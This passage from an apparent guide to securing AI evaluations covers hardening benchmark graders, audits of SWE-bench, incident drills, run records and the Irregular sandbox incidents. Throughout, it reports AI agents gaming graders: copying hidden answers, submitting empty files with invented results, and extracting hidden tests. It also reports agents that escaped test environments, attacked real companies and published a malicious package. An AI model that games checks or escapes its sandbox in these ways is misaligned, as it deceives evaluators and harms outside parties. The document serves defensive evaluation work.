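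The patches to SkillsBench and SWE-bench Verified each stopped a known trick but left the agent in control of something the grader relied on. An attacker who keeps that control can usually find another trick. One patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the new exploit used larger files. The other refused changes to files with certain names, so the new exploit used a name that was not on the list.

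A redesign takes away the agent's control over the data that the grader reads. According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether that data came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. When the agent stops, the harness copies the agent's work out of the sandbox. The work then runs in an environment the agent has never touched, and a separate program that holds the expected answers scores it.

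SWE-bench shows that a fresh container is not enough for coding tasks. The grader also has to stop relying on the test report. In the leap-year example, a program outside the container could send years to the agent's code, receive a yes or no for each, and compare the replies with answers that were never in the container. The agent's code could still give wrong answers, but it could no longer report that it had passed.

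A partial redesign of SWE-bench Pro moved the program that reads the test log to the host machine, closed the network, and made the test workspace read-only. It also rejected any run in which a required test had failed. A new exploit then failed on all 465 tasks in languages other than Python, but it passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks. On those 171, the agent's code could still write false results into the log, and the relocated program accepted them.

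Patching a benchmark with a shared environment is mostly wasted effort against a determined attacker. Benchmark authors still have a reason to keep patching, because a redesign takes more work and makes new scores no longer directly comparable with old ones.

### How far the audit can be trusted

BenchJack can read all of the grader's source code, which an agent usually can't do during an evaluation. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured what attackers can do without that access in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They gave three frontier models the task descriptions from five benchmarks of command-line work and told them to pass without solving the tasks. The models succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. They hacked 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while BenchJack's exploit passed every Terminal-Bench task.

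The two results are compatible because BenchJack shows that an exploit exists, while Zhong and colleagues show how often current models find one when told to cheat but unable to see the grader. Access to the grader's code makes a large difference. On KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors, the score depends on how much faster the model's program is than a reference program. One attacker with access to the grader's code slowed the reference down and obtained a reported speedup of more than 90,000 times. A stronger model without the code never found this method in 49 attempts.

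It still makes sense for evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the code. Many benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the grader during training or be able to find it online. Agents also try to learn how their graders work, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A more serious limitation is that Claude Code drove both the attack and the defence. If it doesn't recognise some type of flaw, it will neither exploit nor repair it, so the flaw will remain when the loop ends. Zhong and colleagues also used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, for both roles, but they then tested the patched graders with stronger models that had taken no part in the patching. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 76% to zero, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in 17% of its attempts, down from 39%. When the researchers told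 it about exploits that people had devised, patching reduced its success rate only from 50% to 39%.

Wang and colleagues call the patched versions of WebArena and OSWorld "unhackable". This means BenchJack, with one coding agent and a limited number of attempts, found no further exploit. The Terminal-Bench results suggest that a stronger attacker, or a person with a new idea, might still find one.

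A bad grader can also have a low hack rate, since one that rejects everything has a hack rate of zero. BenchJack's loop has no step to confirm that correct work still passes, and two of its patches look doubtful for this reason. One patch to OSWorld gives zero on any task whose expected answer would come from the agent's own machine, however well the agent does. A patch to MLE-bench requires a score above the gold-medal threshold, where matching it used to be enough. In one competition the threshold is the maximum score, so a perfect honest submission can no longer win gold. This was the only MLE-bench competition that BenchJack failed to hack after the patch, and Wang and colleagues count it as a success for the defence.

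Zhong and colleagues added a third agent, a solver, which attempts each task honestly after every patch. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch. This helps, but on Terminal-Bench the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, which was to repair a statistical program, the new tests also rejected solutions that changed the method in reasonable ways.

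On KernelBench, the researchers saved time by checking patches against a single reference solution. The final grader rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from the two test models. The patches had blocked a standard function that honest solutions normally use but the reference solution did not. After the researchers had the worst patches relaxed, the grader accepted 98% of one model's honest solutions and 92% of the other's, and still rejected all the attacks.

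Some tasks can't be graded properly in their current environment. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so changing the tests can't fix the grading. The only fixes are to change the environment or drop the task.

A later method, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), starts from an environment where the grader is already separate from the agent, then alternates attacks and repairs. The attacker can read the grader's code but cannot edit it. A judge classifies each successful attempt as a hack, a real solution or an unexplained reward, so that the repairs don't target real solutions. This order fits BenchJack's results, in which patches held best where the grader was already separate.

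### Which exploits models actually use

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether models use BenchJack's exploits in normal evaluations, and that some exploits may be hard for a model to construct.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts that nobody suggested. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and restoring damaged records. They can be solved honestly, but the environment also contains opportunities to cheat. Thaman modelled the environment on common practice, with grading scripts and leftover data where the agent can read them, and says he added no deliberate weaknesses. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring.

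The benchmark measures success and cheating separately. A program outside the sandbox recomputes the correct result, while fixed rules search the logs for six types of shortcut. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file. It found the finished answer in a directory that the task had not mentioned and copied it, using two tool calls instead of the roughly eight needed to do the task honestly. The answer was correct, but the run counted as an exploit. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

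Among 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the tasks harder without adding shortcuts, and the median honest solution rose from 12 tool calls to 23. Every model cheated more often on the harder tasks, with rates ranging from 1.2% of runs for Opus 4.5 to 22.3% for R1-Zero. For models that started near zero, each increase could be due to chance, but all 13 rates rose. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that is honest on easy tasks will stay honest on hard ones.

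These rates are lower bounds because the rules may miss new kinds of exploit. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Reading the models' reasoning would also have missed some exploits, because among the models that reveal it, 28% of exploits came without any explicit justification.

Thaman also tested a hardened environment, with stricter output formats, protected grading files, explicit checks of each step and less access to files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. BenchJack found that patches often fail, but it was searching for any possible exploit, whereas most of Thaman's agents were trying to finish a task and took a shortcut when one was convenient. Patches may therefore be worthwhile even on a benchmark that needs a redesign, as long as nobody assumes they will stop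 an agent that is determined to find an exploit.

### How cheating changes a score

The effect of exploits on a score depends on how many tasks the model would otherwise fail. Let *s* be the share of tasks that the model really solves, and *h* the share of the remaining tasks that it passes by exploit. If the grader accepts all correct work, then:

observed score = *s* + (1 − *s*)*h*

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks (*s* = 0.40) and passes 30% of the other 60 by exploit (*h* = 0.30). It passes 18 tasks without solving them, and its score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58.

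The value of *h* is usually much lower than the hack rate. If every task can be exploited but the model exploits only 5% of the tasks it can't solve, then *h* is 0.05 and the score is 0.43. BenchJack's results indicate how high *h* could be, but evaluators have to study real runs to find its actual value. Thaman's exploit rates are not values of *h* either, because they include runs in which the agent also reached the right answer and runs in which the exploit earned no credit.

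Cheating can also reverse a ranking. A model that solves half the tasks and never cheats scores 0.50, below the 0.58 of the weaker model in the example. Even if every model has the same *h*, cheating shrinks the differences between their scores. With *h* at 0.30, models that really solve 20% and 60% of the tasks score 0.44 and 0.72, so a gap of 40 points becomes 28.

An evaluator who knows *h* can recover the true solve rate as (observed score − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In practice, the evaluator knows only how much cheating the reviewers detected. It is also unclear how to treat a task on which the model cheated but might have succeeded honestly.

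METR (2026) ran into both problems when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A task's length is the time a person would need to complete it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

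| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating the horizon.

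METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so another evaluator might get a different rate from the same model. No scoring rule can fix this afterwards, so METR would need tasks on which the exploits don't work.

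### When the grader rejects correct work

OpenAI has audited two widely used coding benchmarks, and most of the errors it found were tests that fail correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

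The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that the description did not. For example, one test checked for a function with a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description did not mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

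Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass the flawed tests, but OpenAI reports that the tests reject correct solutions. The mistake matters because overly strict tests make a model look weaker, while exploitable tests make it look stronger. It doesn't affect BenchJack's results, which come from exploits that Wang and colleagues ran.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It corresponds to 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 tasks.

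Overly strict tests can also expose a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some tasks. BenchJack would not have found this problem because its rules forbid exploits from using memorised answers.

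OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, while human engineers put the number at 249.

This second audit did find some false passes. Some tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the figure from the agent review was 4.1%. These false passes don't involve cheating, since an agent can mistakenly believe that it has finished and still receive full marks.

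The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 70% work, so at least 10% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the models passed anyway. They may have guessed unstated requirements, remembered the original code or benefited from weak tests, and the score alone can't show which.

SWE-bench Pro was also one of the four benchmarks on which BenchJack's patches worked best. Reducing the hack rate to under 10% would not have fixed most of the faults OpenAI found, because an attacker who is only trying to pass has no reason to report that a test is too strict.

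### Simple controls for any grader

An evaluator can catch many of these errors without BenchJack by giving the grader work whose proper score is already known. In the leap-year task, the controls could look like this:

| Control | Example | Expected score | What a different score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | The faulty function stays as it was | Fail | The grader gives credit without checking the work |
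| A known correct answer | A repair that follows the full calendar rule | Pass | The task is broken or the tests are too strict |
| A known wrong answer | A repair that works for 2024 but treats 1900 as a leap year | Fail | The tests cover too little |

An agent that does nothing is the easiest control to run, since the same empty program works on every task. The Agent-Eval Checklist includes it. This control can find basic errors. Before it was patched, Terminal-Bench counted a run as a success if the tests produced no results. BenchJack's instructions describe another benchmark, FieldWorkArena, whose grader checked that the last message came from the agent but not what it said.

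Another useful test is to run an agent that immediately declares every task impossible. In OSWorld, that answer is correct for about 30 tasks, and an agent could collect the points for them without looking at the screen. A later patch required three other actions first, so BenchJack's new exploit waited three times before declaring the task impossible. A better grader would require the agent to explain why the task is impossible and check the explanation.

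Most benchmarks come with a reference solution that can serve as the known correct answer, but KernelBench shows the risk of relying on only one. The evaluator should use several correct solutions that take different approaches, preferably written by people who have not seen the tests, because someone who has will naturally use the function names in them.

Known wrong answers take the most work because they have to be plausible. The evaluator learns very little from an obviously broken program, since almost any test will reject it. One easy method is to remove part of the reference solution, such as the rule for centuries in the leap-year function. Another is to collect incomplete repairs from earlier runs and have an engineer confirm what is missing. The evaluator should also include a wrong repair with an altered test report.

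If the grader is a model, the evaluator needs to run each control several times, because the verdict may vary. The wrong answers used as controls should include some that are long and confident, and some containing text that tells the grader to approve them.

These controls catch only the errors that somebody thought to include, so an agent may still find an exploit that they miss. But unlike an attack alone, they test for both false passes and false failures. Rerunning them after every patch would have shown that the final KernelBench grader rejected honest work, provided that the correct answers included one that used the standard function.

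## Testing alerts, shutdown and run records

Any barrier may fail, and the damage then depends on how quickly somebody stops the agent. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published stayed on PyPI for about an hour, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), and 15 real systems ran it. An alarm doesn't guarantee a quick response. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the run continue after one went off. An evaluator has to set off the alarm on purpose to find out whether the alarm, the staff and the shutdown command work together.

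The US agencies responsible for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) have published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) It recommends that organisations run drills, agree in advance on how to rate an incident's severity, and build ways to quickly block or end an agent's activity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also recommends that operators test their emergency shutdown procedures and use credentials they can revoke quickly.

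### How to run a drill

A drill follows a simulated breach from the first sign to the final report:

1. The tester plants a harmless sign of a breach and notes the time.
2. She records when an alert reaches a person who can act on it.
3. She records when somebody decides to stop the run.
4. She records when the agent has lost all its access.
5. She records when a colleague, playing an affected company, receives a notice.
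6. She gives the logs to someone who has not seen her plan and asks what happened.

The sign can be a connection to a server that the evaluator owns, or the use of a decoy password that no task requires. The US agencies recommend such decoys, known as canaries, for detecting agents outside their bounds. Canaries suit cyber evaluations because the agent's task is to attack something, which makes ordinary security tools raise too many false alarms. An alert about the decoy password deserves attention because no legitimate solution uses it.

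In most drills, a script can take the agent's place and carry out a fixed list of actions. This makes the drill safer and gives the tester an exact list to compare with the logs. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI systems as attackers only where their out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. The staff on call should not know about the drill beforehand, but one supervisor must know in order to call it off if a real incident begins.

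Step 4 needs its own evidence, because an order to stop may not end everything the agent has started. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent has lost its access and stopped acting, and recommends testing agents while they work as a team. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so stopping one run would have achieved little. An evaluator can rehearse shutting down a group of agents by running several scripts that share messages, raising an alert about one of them, and seeing whether the staff find the others.

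Deciding beforehand what staff may shut down also helps. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends a containment decision tree that covers what a team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. In an evaluation, cutting off a shared package service may interrupt hundreds of unrelated runs, and staff who first consider this during an incident will probably hesitate.

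The notice in step 5 can also go from an outsider to the evaluator, since an outsider may notice the breach first, as Hugging Face did. The US agencies recommend a channel for reports from outsiders. To test this, a colleague could send the evaluator a report from an invented company, giving only a time and a network address, and measure how long the staff take to find the run. The colleague should use the contact address that a stranger would find.

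Discussion exercises are cheaper than live drills and can cover the same decisions. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes two such exercises with industry, the second of which tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but teams need a live drill to find out whether the shutdown command leaves a program running.

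### What to measure

Four measures cover most of the response:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the planted event to the first alert that reaches a person who can act |
| Time to stop | From that alert until every agent and program involved has lost its access |
| Share of planted events noticed | Events that staff noticed during the run, divided by events planted |
| Share of actions recoverable | Scripted actions that a reviewer can reconstruct and assign to the right run, divided by all scripted actions |

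An agent could do harm both before an alert and between the alert and shutdown. AISI's July incident shows why an evaluator should measure these two periods separately. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and Blaze Media reports that staff stopped the related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour. But the tests had begun on 25 July, so agents may have been acting outside their task for up to three days before the alert.

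The average time to detect also means little without the share of events noticed, because missed events are left out of the average. A team that notices one event within a minute and misses nine others still has an average time of under a minute.

### A drill with numbers

Suppose an evaluator runs the Python bug-fixing test in 60 sandboxes overnight. A tester replaces one agent with a script that takes 50 harmless actions. Ten of them contact a server that the evaluator owns and uses to stand in for an outside company. The tester has opened a route through the package service to that server's address only. The script makes the first contact at 02:00 and starts a background program that makes another every ten minutes.

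| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The script contacts the server for the first time |
| 02:14 | An alert reaches the engineer on call |
| 02:45 | The head of the evaluation answers the phone and agrees to stop the run |
| 02:51 | The engineer stops the harness |
| 03:30 | The background program makes its last contact, just before the engineer deletes the sandbox |
| 06:30 | The colleague who plays the outside company receives a notice |

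The time to detect is 14 minutes and the time to stop is 76, so the script had access to the outside server for 90 minutes. The evaluator's incident log might well record 51 minutes, because the harness stopped at 02:51. The server's log has the right figure because it is outside the environment that the staff were shutting down.

A better alarm could have saved at most 14 of the 90 minutes. The engineer spent 31 minutes waiting for permission and 39 finding and ending the background program. If she could have stopped the run without permission, and the stop command had also deleted the sandbox, the response would have taken about 20 minutes. These changes cost much less than a new monitoring system, and they matter more as agents get faster. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than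 people can react. The evaluator can make the shutdown automatic for the clearest warning signs, such as the use of a decoy password.

Over several nights the tester plants eight events, including this one:

| Planted sign | Planted | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with an outside server | 2 | 2 |
| Use of a decoy password | 2 | 2 |
| A message from one sandbox to another | 2 | 1 |
| A monitoring program that stops reporting | 2 | 0 |

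The staff noticed five of the eight events, or about 63%, though eight is too few for a reliable percentage. In the last row, nobody noticed when the monitoring went silent, so an agent that disabled it would have run unmonitored for the rest of the night. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US guidance recommends shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity.

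Finally, a colleague who has not seen the script tries to reconstruct what happened that night. She recovers 41 of the 50 actions (82%), including 38 of the 40 inside the sandbox but only three of the ten that reached the outside server. The harness had recorded the command that started the background program but not what the program did next. The package service had logged all ten contacts under a credential that every sandbox shared, so she could confidently link only three of them to this run. An affected company would care most about the seven she missed. The evaluator should therefore report the recoverable share separately for actions that left the sandbox, and give each run its own credential.

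After the repairs, the tester runs the same script again. The US agencies recommend a similar check after a real incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they want organisations to verify that the stronger controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agent did. A replay before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July might not have exposed the agents' next route out, but it could have shown whether the alarms and the shutdown had improved.

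### Evidence that survives the run

If the log of a harmful run is missing, investigators can't count on rerunning the same model on the same task to see what happened. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Forrester wants the logs to capture the model, prompt, goal, tools, credentials, intermediate decisions, network paths and effects on outside systems. The US agencies also ask organisations to keep rejected actions and tool calls. These are easy to discard because they had no effect, but they can show that an agent was looking for a way out hours before it found one. The agencies want time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs and recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

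Organisations must also keep logs until somebody needs them. Anthropic began its review at least 12 weeks after the earliest of Irregular's misconfigured evaluations. If anyone had deleted the logs after 60 days, the review would have missed those runs. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues for keeping logs long enough and out of the agent's reach. But long retention can conflict with privacy rules and a company's own deletion schedules. National Law Review advises organisations to settle these conflicts before an incident.

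### What a run record must hold

Detailed logs are bulky, so an evaluator with 100,000 runs needs a quick way to find the relevant ones. A run record is a short, dated summary of one run that shows where to find its evidence. A commentary in SC Media compares run records to the records software teams keep of each deployment to check later which version ran, with which settings, and who approved it.

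| Entry | Example from the Python test | What it helps to establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | Version 3.2 | Whether the run used faulty software |
| Effective network policy | Package service only; test connection to an outside server failed at 01:55 | Whether the agent could reach the internet |
| Targets | Copy of one code repository; no invented company names | Whether a target had a real owner |
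| Model and safeguard settings | Model version; misuse classifiers off | Whether the run matched what the developer had authorised |
| Shared services | Package service B, also in use by 59 other sandboxes | Whether a fault or message could have spread between runs |
| Dates | Start and end times | Whether the run fell within the period of the fault |
| Location of evidence | Identifier for the transcript and network log | Where to look, and when the logs will expire |

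The word "effective" in the second row matters because the actual settings can differ from the plan. In Irregular's case, an entry copied from the plan would have listed the environment as having no internet access, so a search of the records for open connections would have missed it. The harness should therefore test the connection at the start of the run and record the result. If the network settings can change during a run, it should test again at the end.

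With such records, an evaluator can tell a customer whether its runs used a faulty configuration. Suppose a customer had 1,200 runs between April and July. In September the evaluator learns that version 3.2 of the harness sometimes left the network open. The records show that 500 of the runs used version 3.2, and that the test connection succeeded in 180 of those. Network logs survive for 150 of the 180 and show contact with an outside address in four.

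| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Network closed | 1,020 |
| Network open, no outside contact | 146 |
| Network open, outside contact | 4 |
| Network open, logs deleted | 30 |

The evaluator can now read four transcripts closely and tell the customer that 30 runs remain in doubt. Without the records, staff would have to search the evidence for all 1,200 runs, if it still existed. Such a job can be much larger, as when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs.

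Evaluators can't tell which runs a fault affected if their records omit the faulty part of the setup. For example, if nobody records which package service each run used, a flaw in one service puts every run in question. Drills can expose such gaps, because the colleague who reconstructs what happened from the records will notice which entries are missing.

### One fault in several laboratories' tests

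The records matter most when an outside firm runs evaluations for several developers, since one mistake can affect them all. A mistake by one such firm, Irregular, affected four developers. In September, Google became the fourth to disclose a case, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular then confirmed that all four disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

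*Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's own account, published on 14 August, concentrates on a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Staff had invented a company name that matched a real domain. The instructions gave the model the simulated company's addresses, and most runs used only those. In a handful of cases, models attacked the real domain, because the environment had internet access by mistake. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

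The company disabled that evaluation, reviewed its logs and says it ensured that affected parties were notified. It also announced that it would:

- expand the manual review of what models do during evaluations
- set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, containment and control of the models
- document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers
- recheck invented names before each run, since somebody may register a matching domain after the test is written
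- publish a white paper on good practice

Irregular's internal team comes closest to setup red teaming, though the company does not say whether the team will attack live environments or run drills. Better documentation would address the misunderstanding with customers about internet access. Both have to fit a schedule in which Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations for a model within 48 to 72 hours. An alarm that takes a week to go off would come after the customer has the results.

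Irregular did not give the total number of affected runs or outside organisations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that a shared cause does not make several attacks a single incident. He added that Irregular's post gave no dates, named no one responsible for the corrective measures and provided no way to verify improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. By contrast, AISI's report on its own incident named the models, counted the runs and actions, and gave detection times.

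The criticism is largely fair. Irregular did not publish the number of simulations, so a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 could mean up to ten cases in 100,000 simulations or up to 100 in a million. The rate is compatible with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006. But Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Blaze Media notes that Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. One configuration error could have affected all three, and a count of the runs with an open connection would settle the question.

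The Record wrote that Irregular did not say whether affected third parties had been notified. This complaint seems mistaken, at least about the post as it now stands, which says twice that they were notified. The post doesn't say when they were notified or how many there were.

Irregular also argues that monitoring is hard because cyber evaluations are full of legitimate attacks. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that solving this problem is essentially Irregular's job. Legitimate attacks do make transcripts hard to monitor. But in an environment that should have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, and a network log can reveal it on the first run without anyone having to judge whether an action looks suspicious.

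The developers' separate announcements made the extent of the problem harder to see. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. In its post of 14 August, the company said it had timed the post to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google's disclosure came five weeks later. Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality, but it could have published the numbers of affected runs and customers without naming anyone.

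### Three contract terms

According to a commentary in SC Media, contracts for AI testing cover the individual engagement but neglect the infrastructure behind it. A typical clause requires the tester to notify the customer if it exposes the customer's data, but may not apply if the tester discovers, during another customer's evaluation, that the shared environment was open to the internet. The commentary proposes three contract terms to close this gap.

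**A record for every run.** The evaluator would supply or keep the entries in the table above. This is the easiest term to meet, because the harness can write the record automatically, and the other two terms depend on it. Storing the transcripts and network logs costs more. The records are sensitive because they show which safeguards a developer switched off and what the test's targets were. The evaluator can keep the full version and give the customer an identifier for each run, so that the customer can ask about it later.

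**Notice of faults found in another customer's test.** The evaluator would have to tell every customer whose runs used the faulty part, no matter whose test revealed the fault. The commentary limits this to material defects, so customers wouldn't be warned about every bug. A useful notice would list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any known contact with outside systems, and the evidence still missing.

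The main objection to this term is confidentiality. With only a few large developers as customers, a notice might let one of them guess that a competitor's unreleased model had attacked somebody. But the recipient can act on a description of the configuration without being told whose model exposed it. Irregular says it warned the developers in late July, before any of them published disclosures about the issue, which suggests that such notice is workable. A contract would make this voluntary warning mandatory and could set a deadline for it.

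An intermediary might also spread lessons between evaluators. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect reports of incidents and near misses confidentially and promptly inform affected parties. A customer would still need its own evaluator to identify the affected runs.

When a material defect comes to light, the customer could have the right to ask the evaluator to check its earlier runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. With good records, this takes a database search. Otherwise it can take weeks, and the answer may still be incomplete because logs have expired or nobody recorded which runs used a changed setting. The evaluator will want to limit how often customers can ask, and requiring a confirmed defect does that. The prospect of a long search also gives evaluators a reason to keep good records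 from the start.

Under this term, the evaluator returns only the results for the customer's own runs, so other customers' data can stay private. But the customer has to trust a firm that is reporting on its own mistake. For a high-risk evaluation, an independent auditor could check a sample of the records under a confidentiality agreement. This audit would be excessive for a test of written answers in which the model has no tools.

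If a customer can get only one of these terms, it should probably ask for the notice. A careful customer can keep some records of its own and ask for a search when it has a reason, but it can't ask about a fault it has never heard of. The record is nearly as important, because a customer that gets a notice without run numbers can't easily tell which runs the fault affected.

None of the terms protects the outsiders whose systems an agent attacks, since they have no contract with the evaluator. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything before it told them. Parnes criticises the US guidance for overlooking victims. The guidance does recommend notifying victims and sharing timelines and transcripts with their response teams, but it is voluntary.

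Australia plans to go further by requiring frontier AI companies to report incidents to the government rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the government announced this after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website and it called the disclosure inadequate. There is no draft law yet, and a report to a government does not by itself notify a small company whose passwords an agent has taken. Until a law requires direct notice, developers can write into their contracts with evaluators that whoever first identifies the affected outside organisation must contact it, without waiting for the parties to agree on a public statement.

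## How often to test, and what a clean result shows

CSET describes red teaming as a snapshot under specific conditions and warns that people often take it for a guarantee. After a clean test, an evaluator therefore has to decide when to test the setup again and how far to trust the result until then.

### What "continuous" can mean

OpenAI calls for continuous red teaming and Forrester for continuous assurance, but neither phrase settles how often anyone should test. An evaluator can combine several schedules:

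| Schedule | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before every run | A program tries to contact an outside server, searches for live credentials and checks invented names | Any fault that nobody wrote a check for |
| After every change | The evaluator repeats saved attacks and the grader controls | New kinds of fault, and faults that appear without a change |
| On fixed dates, and before high-risk evaluations | Specialists and the strongest available model spend days attacking the setup | Faults that appear and do damage between two dates |

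Testing after changes is already common advice for AI products. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password, recommends automatically running predefined attacks after model updates, prompt changes and agent reconfigurations. Such attacks are good at catching known faults that have come back but are unlikely to find new ones, so the evaluator still needs specialists from time to time.

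Monitoring doesn't replace these tests, because an alarm goes off only after an agent has done something. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until Anthropic's additional monitoring detected it in July, after agents had attacked outsiders.

### Changes that void an earlier pass

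When a setup passes a test, the result applies to that setup and that attacker. A change to either one can void it:

| Change | Why the earlier pass no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may find flaws that earlier models missed | Escape attempts and attacks on the grader |
| New harness version | It may start sandboxes with different settings or read results differently | Connection and credential checks, and grader controls |
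| New version of a dependency, such as the package service | It may contain new flaws or reset a setting | Connection checks, and the test that assumes a takeover of the service |
| New scenario | It brings new names, targets and tasks | The search for real owners of invented names, and the solvability check |
| New supplier | Nobody has tested this supplier's machines | Everything |

A repair is also a change, as OpenAI's rebuilt package service showed, so an evaluator should test a repaired service before reopening it. Some changes happen outside the setup. A stranger can register a domain that matches an invented company, or somebody can publish a vulnerability in software the evaluator has used for years. Testing on fixed dates helps catch these changes.

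Some results no longer hold for a stronger model, even when the setup is the same. If a model tries to escape and fails, the evaluator learns only that this model did not find a usable flaw within its budget. The setup may still contain flaws that are harder to find or exploit. For example, Mythos Preview, given a larger budget, solved SandboxEscapeBench scenarios that every model in the original study had failed, although the planted weaknesses had not changed.

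The results of simple measurements stay valid longer. A sandbox that cannot open a direct connection to an outside server still cannot open one when a different model runs inside it. When the model changes, the evaluator therefore has to repeat the escape attempts and grader attacks but can keep many of the other results.

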